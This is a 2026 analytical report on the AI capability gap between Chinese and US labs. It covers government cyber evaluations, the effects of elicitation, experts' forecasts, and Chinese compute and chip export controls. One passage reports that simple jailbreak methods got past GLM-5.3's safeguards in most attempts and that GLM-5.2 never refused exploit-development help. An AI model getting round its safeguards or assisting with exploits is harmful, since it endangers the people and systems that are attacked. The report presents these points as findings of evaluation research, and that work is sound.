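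The lower end comes from 70 short tasks. Some need only a general technical background, while eight would normally need someone with at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper end of UK AISI's headline range comes from longer exercises such as The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this exercise was more than seven months, so it falls outside the headline range. The agency considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

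A shorter lag in months may not mean a smaller gap in ability. UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those the lagging models can handle.

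Whether the gap in ability has narrowed depends on how fast models were improving in 2025. Suppose the length of tasks that models can complete was already doubling every 4.7 months, the rate estimated in February. Then the old lag of six to ten months meant the leading models could complete tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as Chinese models could, and the gap has narrowed. But in November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the old lag meant tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long, and the gap has not narrowed. The February estimate is probably better because it uses more data, so the gap has likely narrowed somewhat.

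### Why one model gets several lags

The results for GLM-5.2 show how much the answer depends on the test.

| Tester | Kind of test | US models it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphistry and Semgrep | Security investigations and finding flaws | Leading US models | Little or none |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
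| CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Long cyber exercise | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported results from two private security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. Both tested skills useful in ordinary security work, which may be easier than the tasks the governments chose.

Even within one agency's results, how far a Chinese model trails the frontier depends on the subject. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. On PortBench it scored well below Opus 4.6, so in that kind of programming it was more than four months behind. Seven months earlier, by contrast, Kimi K2 Thinking was strong in mathematics and weak in cyber.

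Lags tend to be longer on longer tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, attributes this to a general ability that open models sometimes lack, known in the industry as "big model smell". UK AISI is more cautious, noting that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one step or because it cannot keep to a plan for long enough, and that the number of steps completed does not show which. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the second explanation, attributing the remaining gap mostly to weaker reliability over long operations and less to a lack of basic knowledge.

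The result also depends on which US model is used for comparison. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so it belongs in a comparison of what American labs can build, but not in one of what the public can use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities.

This jump did not affect GLM-5.2's backward-looking lag. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, so it would have been four months behind even if Anthropic had built nothing better in April. A forecaster in June might have added the seven months to the four and expected Chinese labs to take most of a year to match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score two months later suggests that this forecast would have been far too long for exploit development, though it may still prove right for longer operations.

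### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can make a good model look very weak. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute found this when it ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞.

On the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute checked the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that marks its work. It then changed three settings at once, which controlled whether the model saw its earlier reasoning and whether the software explicitly turned on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

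Opus 4.8 scored 5.22 in the institute's tests. GLM-5.3 looked far worse than Opus 4.8 with the original settings and far better with the new ones. The institute could not say which of the three changes was responsible, and it warned that a model may have an ability that a particular test does not reveal.

This was an extreme case, but small differences are common. GLM-5.2 scored 17.5% on ExploitBench in the Japanese institute's first run and 21.0% in its second. It scored 21.4% in CAISI's July report and 24.4% in the joint assessment a few days later. The last two scores differ by more than three times the standard error CAISI reported, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

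Scores also depend on the prompt. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used an instruction Z.ai recommends, which asks the model to set out its answer in a particular format. Without that instruction, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower, a bigger difference than any between it and the top US models on those tests.

These errors usually make the tested model look worse than it is. If testers know American models better, or get more help from the companies that make them, poor elicitation will exaggerate the Chinese lag. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

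A fixed token budget has a similar effect for anyone who cares about cost. A full run of UK AISI's long exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs. Equal dollar budgets would be at least as realistic as equal token budgets, and would favour the Chinese models.

### Can a US agency judge Chinese models fairly?

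CAISI has an obvious conflict of interest, because it is part of a government that wants American companies to win and is also those companies' main point of contact in Washington. When it published its first DeepSeek assessment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. The Decoder suspected a political agenda behind the V4 assessment as well.

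CAISI's methods give some protection against bias. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was working properly. Its findings have also not always suited the US government. In May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, though in 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable US one.

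UK AISI's results also support CAISI's, because on short cyber tasks it matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI did. But this confirmation is not fully independent, since Britain is an American ally and the two agencies work together. The same result from a Chinese or Swiss laboratory would be more convincing.

Outsiders cannot check PortBench for mistakes or bias because it is private, and CAISI built it itself. V4 also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs, and that partly eases the concern.

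*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 in some security researchers' private tests, which measured how well models find and exploit flaws the researchers had already discovered. CAISI and UK AISI, however, rated its successor, GLM-5.2, only level with Opus 4.6. The researchers' tests have the same weakness as PortBench and are probably much smaller.

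The agencies also tested the American models in a form that most people cannot use. For the capability tests, CAISI ran Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their outer safeguards switched off so they would not refuse cyber tasks. This is right for measuring what the labs have built, but it exaggerates the American advantage for ordinary users, whose requests the safeguards may block. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that result, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help with exploit development.

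Kimi K3's overall cyber score is the least certain of the official results because it is based only on ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and gave the score a wider margin of error than other models' scores. They said the way they had to host Kimi K3 limited the tests they could run. The general conclusion that Kimi K3 is behind is more certain than the score, because the model was also far behind on The Last Ones, which tests different skills.

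CAISI has assessed two Chinese models since GLM-5.2, but only on cyber tests. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes nothing on Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. So CAISI's most recent estimate of a Chinese model's overall lag is still the six months it found for GLM-5.2 in July.

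## Estimates by lab leaders and analysts

Lab leaders and analysts can consider things that benchmarks miss, such as unreleased models, conversations with rival researchers and how well a model does their own work. But most have something to gain from a particular answer, and many take their numbers from the same public benchmarks. In 2026 their estimates of how far Chinese labs trailed ranged from a few weeks to a year, mostly because these leaders and analysts were answering different questions.

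In the spring of 2026, the usual estimate was that Chinese labs were seven months behind Western ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, called this the general view. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of about the same size. Neither presents the figure as a new measurement, and it matches Epoch AI's average, so the two should probably count as one estimate.

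### Estimates from Chinese labs

DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model, *DeepSeek-V4* (April 2026), put the company about three to six months behind the best models. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* noted that this was unusual for a launch, when companies normally stress the comparisons they win.

The figure applies only to standard reasoning benchmarks, where V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then between four and just over five months old, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On agentic work, V4 Pro scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5, then seven months old, and close to Claude Opus 4.5, then five months old, in DeepSeek's internal tests. By DeepSeek's own evidence, its lag on agentic work was five to seven months, not far from the eight months CAISI estimated a week later.

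DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month gap covered only reasoning, but commentators soon applied it more broadly. The Council on Foreign Relations applied it to V4 as a whole and concluded that the model showed no sign that the gap was shrinking. The estimate is best treated as a low one, because DeepSeek chose the tests and had a commercial reason to report a small gap. But it could not safely have claimed parity, since anyone could download V4 and check.

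Other Chinese researchers have been more pessimistic. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Lin's reason was that American labs could use a great deal of compute for new research, while Chinese labs needed most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. The warning is more credible because Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong only days before, which gave Tang a strong reason to sound confident.

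Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, was more optimistic. He told Reuters in March 2025 that China had been six to nine months behind in everything, but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. The average lag across all areas would probably have been longer than three months.

### Estimates from American lab leaders

According to gentic.news, a small site relaying a social media post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in the spring of 2026 that China would reproduce the abilities of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, within 12 months. The forecast concerns one especially strong model, and 12 months is an upper limit, so it is compatible with a Chinese lag of seven months, or even four, at the time.

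Anthropic's warnings have become more urgent. Testifying to the Senate for the company in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026, an Anthropic policy paper described two scenarios for 2028, in one of which China catches up or overtakes because America has failed to tighten its chip controls. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reported the company as saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. The article appeared on 16 July, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so the company had not simply reacted to the new model.

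Other American executives made their best-known remarks before Kimi K3:

- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese labs had not yet shown they could invent something beyond the frontier.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators in May 2025 that the American lead was hard to measure but not very long.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then issued a statement putting it "nanoseconds behind".

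Huang's remark is the least useful of these as an estimate, because "nanoseconds" is a figure of speech and he was talking about energy, regulation and chips as well as models. Hassabis's is the most useful because it distinguishes matching the frontier from advancing it, and a lab can match the frontier for years without advancing it.

### Had China caught up in July?

Analysts disagreed most sharply this year over Kimi K3. "China has caught up in frontier AI", a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said the US lead had shrunk from the conventional estimate of six to eight months to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios went further and declared that America's commanding lead was gone.

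The Artificial Analysis index supported Fedasiuk's number, since it put Kimi K3 at most seven weeks behind. But the number doesn't really support the report's title, since a lab that is weeks behind has not caught up.

Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated a longer lag from much the same evidence. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he wrote that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier range of six to nine that was itself debated. He did not calculate this figure, and he applied it loosely to both the gap between open and closed models and the gap between China and America.

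Lambert also argued that Kimi K3 was no fluke, because Moonshot had improved all the usual ingredients together, including data, model design and training tasks. Moonshot reported getting about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as it had with Kimi K2. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, had done well in 2025 because DeepSeek turned to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. Lambert pointed out that following other labs is cheaper than inventing new methods. He also said that Chinese labs had fewer customers to serve and so could use more of their limited compute for training. This conflicts with what Lin had said in January, and it was becoming less true, because demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers.

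The blogger scaling01 rejected the claim that China had caught up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Kimi K3 was about five months behind, and scaling01 thought that even this was too generous. US labs spend longer on safety testing before release, which could add a month to the true lag, and they seemed to be holding back their strongest models. (Outsiders can't easily check either point.)

By extending the trend in Chinese models' scores, scaling01 estimated that they would reach Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. The likely range was about nine to 14 months. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reached that score in late December 2026, less than nine months after the announcement and more than two months earlier than the line for all Chinese models. These estimates assume that Chinese progress continues at its recent rate.

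ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that within two months Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. A fall in rank can exaggerate a change in relative ability, since several models can pass another by only a point or two. But lags grow between launches. If Kimi K3 was seven weeks behind on 16 July and no other Chinese lab improved on it, the lag had grown to almost five months by 23 October, when Moonshot released its successor. Fedasiuk's figure was reasonable for one kind of test on launch day, but Lambert's better described the following months.

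Few of the lab leaders and analysts have given a new estimate since July. Within days of the launch, Fedasiuk said, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on" (quoted in Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*), though the remark may have been as much about Washington's policy as about the models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more", but in July Chan wrote that Kimi K3 proved Chinese abilities were real, without saying how far behind they remained. By late November, the press was again discussing longer lags. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggested a lag of up to nine months, citing chip shortages and a crackdown on distillation.

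### Different questions and real disagreement

Most of the spread in the 2026 estimates disappears when they are grouped by question. The last column uses the midpoint of each range and counts "a matter of weeks" as a month and a half.

| Question | Estimates | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| In spring, how old was the US model that the best Chinese model equalled? | DeepSeek: 3–6 months; Mahmood: about 7 | 2.5 months |
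| In July, how old was the US model that Kimi K3 equalled? | Fedasiuk: weeks; Lambert: 3–5 months; scaling01: 4.4–5.3 | about 3 months |
| How long will China take to match Mythos? | Amodei: up to 12 months; scaling01: about 11 | about 1 month |

The shortest and longest estimates are more than ten months apart, but people answering the same question at about the same time differed by three months at most. So less than a third of the spread is disagreement about the same thing. (Amodei counted from the day of the prediction and scaling01 from the announcement of Mythos Preview, but both were in the spring.)

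The three-month difference between Fedasiuk's and scaling01's estimates depends mostly on the choice of test. The Artificial Analysis index gives roughly Fedasiuk's estimate, and Epoch AI's index gives scaling01's. The two analysts disagree about which kind of test better measures a frontier model.

Estimates also differ on whether a Chinese lab will ever lead. Lambert expected American companies to stay ahead because they can raise more money, but thought that Kimi K3 should make most people increase their estimate of the chance that China overtakes the US. Lin had put a similar chance below one in five. scaling01's trend lines showed Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the lines never crossed on Epoch AI's index.

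### Who gains from a small gap

People use a small gap to argue for opposite policies, so commercial and political interests do not all push the estimates in one direction. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, took Kimi K3 as a reason not to regulate American labs, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block releases of unsafe frontier models. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's advance could be a "gift" to American companies that oppose regulation. Huang could use the same gap to argue that export controls have failed and Nvidia should be free to sell to China.

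Amodei's position requires America to have a real but fragile lead over China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a coordinated slowdown could allow more time for safety work without giving up that lead. That argument would be hard to defend if China were only weeks behind. Amodei also wants strict chip controls, which are easier to defend if China is close. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

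Chinese state media dismissed the September essay as self-interested. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint from the nationalist Global Times, quoted an expert who called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless". Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but it has also given up revenue. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, it became the only frontier lab to refuse service to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. This suggests that Anthropic believes what it says about the danger, though that belief may still bias its estimate of the gap.

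Lambert, who has a stake in the success of open models, points out that companies selling closed models have a reason to play down open ones, which customers can run without paying those companies. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that US lab leaders would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition. The lobbying is decent evidence that the labs fear losing sales, but weak evidence of the size of the lag, because a cheap model that is six months behind can still take plenty of customers.

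Some Chinese researchers have motives beyond money or national pride. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in September that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could not be trusted to make it so (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Someone with these views may be eager to believe that open models can keep up.

Estimates deserve extra weight when they are unfavorable to the speaker's own side. Tang's warning is one example. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, provided another when he said that Kimi K3 was a very good model and that distillation could not explain its performance.

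### How earlier forecasts turned out

The oldest estimates of China's lag were far too high. Chow reports that when the United States first restricted chip sales in October 2022, some experts thought American technology was three or more years ahead, and DW reports past estimates of up to five years. Some of these estimates probably concerned chips as much as models. The longest lag in models that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is 14 months.

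By early 2025 the experts were much closer. That March, the Foundation for American Innovation's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* reported that most of the experts its author spoke to put China at most six to nine months behind. Epoch AI's later average of seven months is in the middle of that range. The article also noted that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 only a month after its release, counting from the full version in December 2024. The lag is four months if counted from OpenAI's September preview.

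The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that Chinese labs would remain three to six months behind and that the gap would stay about the same size. It argued that America had perhaps five times as much computing power as China, but that this was divided among many companies, so no single American lab had close to a fivefold advantage over China as a whole. On Epoch AI's index, the average lag barely changed in the first eight months of 2026, as predicted, but it was slightly longer than predicted. Other measures fit the predicted size.

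Forecasts from the first half of 2026 did worse. On popular rankings, Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier months before Amodei, Musk and many others had expected any Chinese model to do so. But Epoch AI's index showed a larger gap, so the forecasters could argue that they had not yet been proven wrong.

In July scaling01 predicted that talk of China catching up would stop once OpenAI and Anthropic released the models they were holding back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and Kimi K3 fell in the rankings, but the talk continued. That month Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told ABC News that the gap was "narrow and fragile", and in October China Daily reported that it was the smallest on record.

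Several predictions are still open. The 12 months Amodei gave for matching Mythos end in spring 2027, and Lin's forecast cannot be checked before 2029. scaling01's prediction of a crossover in late 2027 cannot be checked exactly, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced the version of the index that the prediction was based on.

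## Chips and data centres

China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 70%, by one estimate from November 2026. Most people who expect Chinese labs to fall further behind point to this difference. But labs seldom disclose how much compute they have or how much they spend on a model, so outsiders estimate these figures from satellite images, chip sales, company accounts and guesses about the models. The estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

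### How outsiders estimate compute

The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI rates chips by comparing their peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is about 2.5 times as fast, so it counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. Peak speed doesn't reflect memory, the links between chips or software quality, so two sites with the same rating may train a model at quite different speeds.

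Satellite images are the best evidence about a single site. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so analysts can count a building's cooling units, estimate how much heat they remove and infer how much power the computers inside can draw. Dividing that power by what each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips. The main risk is that the images don't show the inside of the building, where the operator may have left racks empty or filled them with older chips.

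Chip sales are more useful for estimating the computing power of whole countries. Analysts multiply the number of chips sold by their speed, but they also have to find out who has them. Epoch AI (2026) divides Nvidia's chips among the largest American buyers using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' reported capital spending. Company accounts are a reliable record of spending but not of chip numbers, because capital spending also includes land and buildings. Nvidia's sales also include smuggled chips, but under the wrong country. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, so its Huawei figures don't show how many any one lab has.

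### A worked training estimate

Analysts can also estimate the compute that went into one model, using a simple rule:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture of experts, only the parameters used for a given token are active.

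Anthropic publishes neither number for Claude. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, guessed both for the Claude Opus 4 models and later revised the guesses in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

| | First guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
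| Operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The revised compute estimate is about a quarter of the first. Nesov set the amount of training data as a multiple of the model's size, so compute scales with the square of the size. Shrinking the model by 31% therefore roughly halves the compute, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

Nesov made the revision because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. According to backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread under that pseudonym, Anthropic has clarified that the 10^26 figure includes post-training.

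"Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more. Nesov chose the revised guess for Opus to fit Kaplan's figure, so it isn't independent support for that figure. Neither number includes experiments and failed runs, which also use a lab's chips.

Estimates for open-weight models should be more accurate, because anyone can look up their size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations before post-training. That is six times as many tokens as in Nesov's revised guess for Opus. Moonshot very probably used less compute than that.

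### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to the Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The remaining four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers, and three of them seemed to be running. In some images, the fans on the cooling towers had coloured ghost images, a sign that they were turning.

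Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the power in use at 170 megawatts, after accounting for the idle building and assuming racks are about 76% full, the reported rate for the area. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips the company would have had available for each building. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

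Horinger's capacity is likely between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents, so it could be from 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's. The figure for Colossus 2 is also uncertain. Cottier and Bye's ratio implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but an earlier version of Epoch AI's directory gave 1.475 million, which would put Horinger at between 5% and 6%.

China's disadvantage at these sites is more in chips than in electricity. By the directory's earlier figures, Colossus 2 had about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Horinger has about 480, so Huawei needs roughly two and a half times as much power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

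### National shares

The 70% and 10% estimates imply that China has about 14% as much compute as the United States. That is twice the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2, so the gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between their flagship sites. Both estimates come from a researcher interviewed on Bloomberg television, whom EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) does not name.

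ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, has estimated China's total compute in two ways. A count of chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign compute came to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or 33 Horingers. The next day, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by a second ChinaTalk writer, estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and reached 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second writer already knew the first result and admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

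National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute any lab can use for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of America's 70% therefore goes to work other than building or running frontier models.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The longer report from Epoch AI gives the underlying figures.

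| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 (estimate) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia sells about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its chips are almost seven times as powerful on average. The practical gap is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of its chips' speed unused.

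Huawei's main problem is getting enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. Chinese companies are only beginning to make it in quantity. Huawei has responded by designing two versions of its newest chip, the Ascend 950. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for processing users' prompts. The 950DT uses faster memory, but Huawei can make far fewer 950DTs. Half of the chips Huawei makes this year will be 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training.

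About a third of China's chips this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The 950 is weaker than the 910C, the chip that fills most of Horinger, at about 0.5 H100-equivalents compared with 0.76. Many of the 910C's processors came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, and it probably chose smaller processors so that fewer would have defects. Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

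Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough to meet demand in China, according to a September report by Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

DeepSeek is the lab most likely to show whether Huawei's Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's. Its early experience with them was poor. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of one DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware at the time. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research told Bloomberg in November that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some training as well as for running models.

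DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger. It would also take half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, so the plan will probably take a while even if the report is right.

Meituan has made a stronger claim for Chinese hardware, saying it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible, and does the same for remarks about Huawei's systems in a leaked transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

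### Three routes to Nvidia chips

Most Chinese developers prefer to train on Nvidia chips when they can get them. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the software for Chinese chips, which has been unstable and badly documented. Chinese companies have obtained Nvidia chips, or access to them, in three ways.

The simplest way for China to get Nvidia chips is to buy them legally. Some arrived before the export controls, and the US government has since licensed the sale of others. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so sales on that scale would have more than doubled ChinaTalk's total for the country. But Hart reports that Chinese buyers have avoided American chips even where licences exist.

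Smugglers bring in other chips, usually through a third country. After the United States barred direct exports, Malaysia's recorded exports of servers to China rose by several billion dollars, at unit prices so high that the machines were almost certainly for AI. The researcher on Bloomberg thought that smuggling had peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, though smugglers may instead have become better at hiding it. The researcher estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power inside China, with legal imports and Chinese-made chips making up roughly a third each.

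Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country and sending their work over the internet. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Such renting was generally legal until November, even with chips too advanced to export to China.

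Rented compute may now matter more than Huawei's production. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimated that China has remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure exceeds Huawei's entire output for 2026, but it is among the least certain in the field because, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out, cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

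### The rule of 19 November

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved against renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) described its purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out three main changes:

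- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whatever the purpose. Qualifying companies with American parents are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.
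- Manufacturers that make chips for designers without US approval have fewer ways to show that the chips fall outside the controls. This should make it harder for a Chinese designer to have advanced chips made abroad.

The rule does not ban renting outright, so its effect depends on how many licences the government grants and what it counts as significant. Enforcement may also be difficult, because a data centre's customer can use another company to hide its identity. Members of Congress are already asking whether officials mishandled an earlier investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

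Early signs suggest that the rule matters. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Inside China, prices for restricted chips have risen. Chinese customers losing access to foreign data centres would explain both price changes, although chip prices move for other reasons too.

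### The delays reported in November

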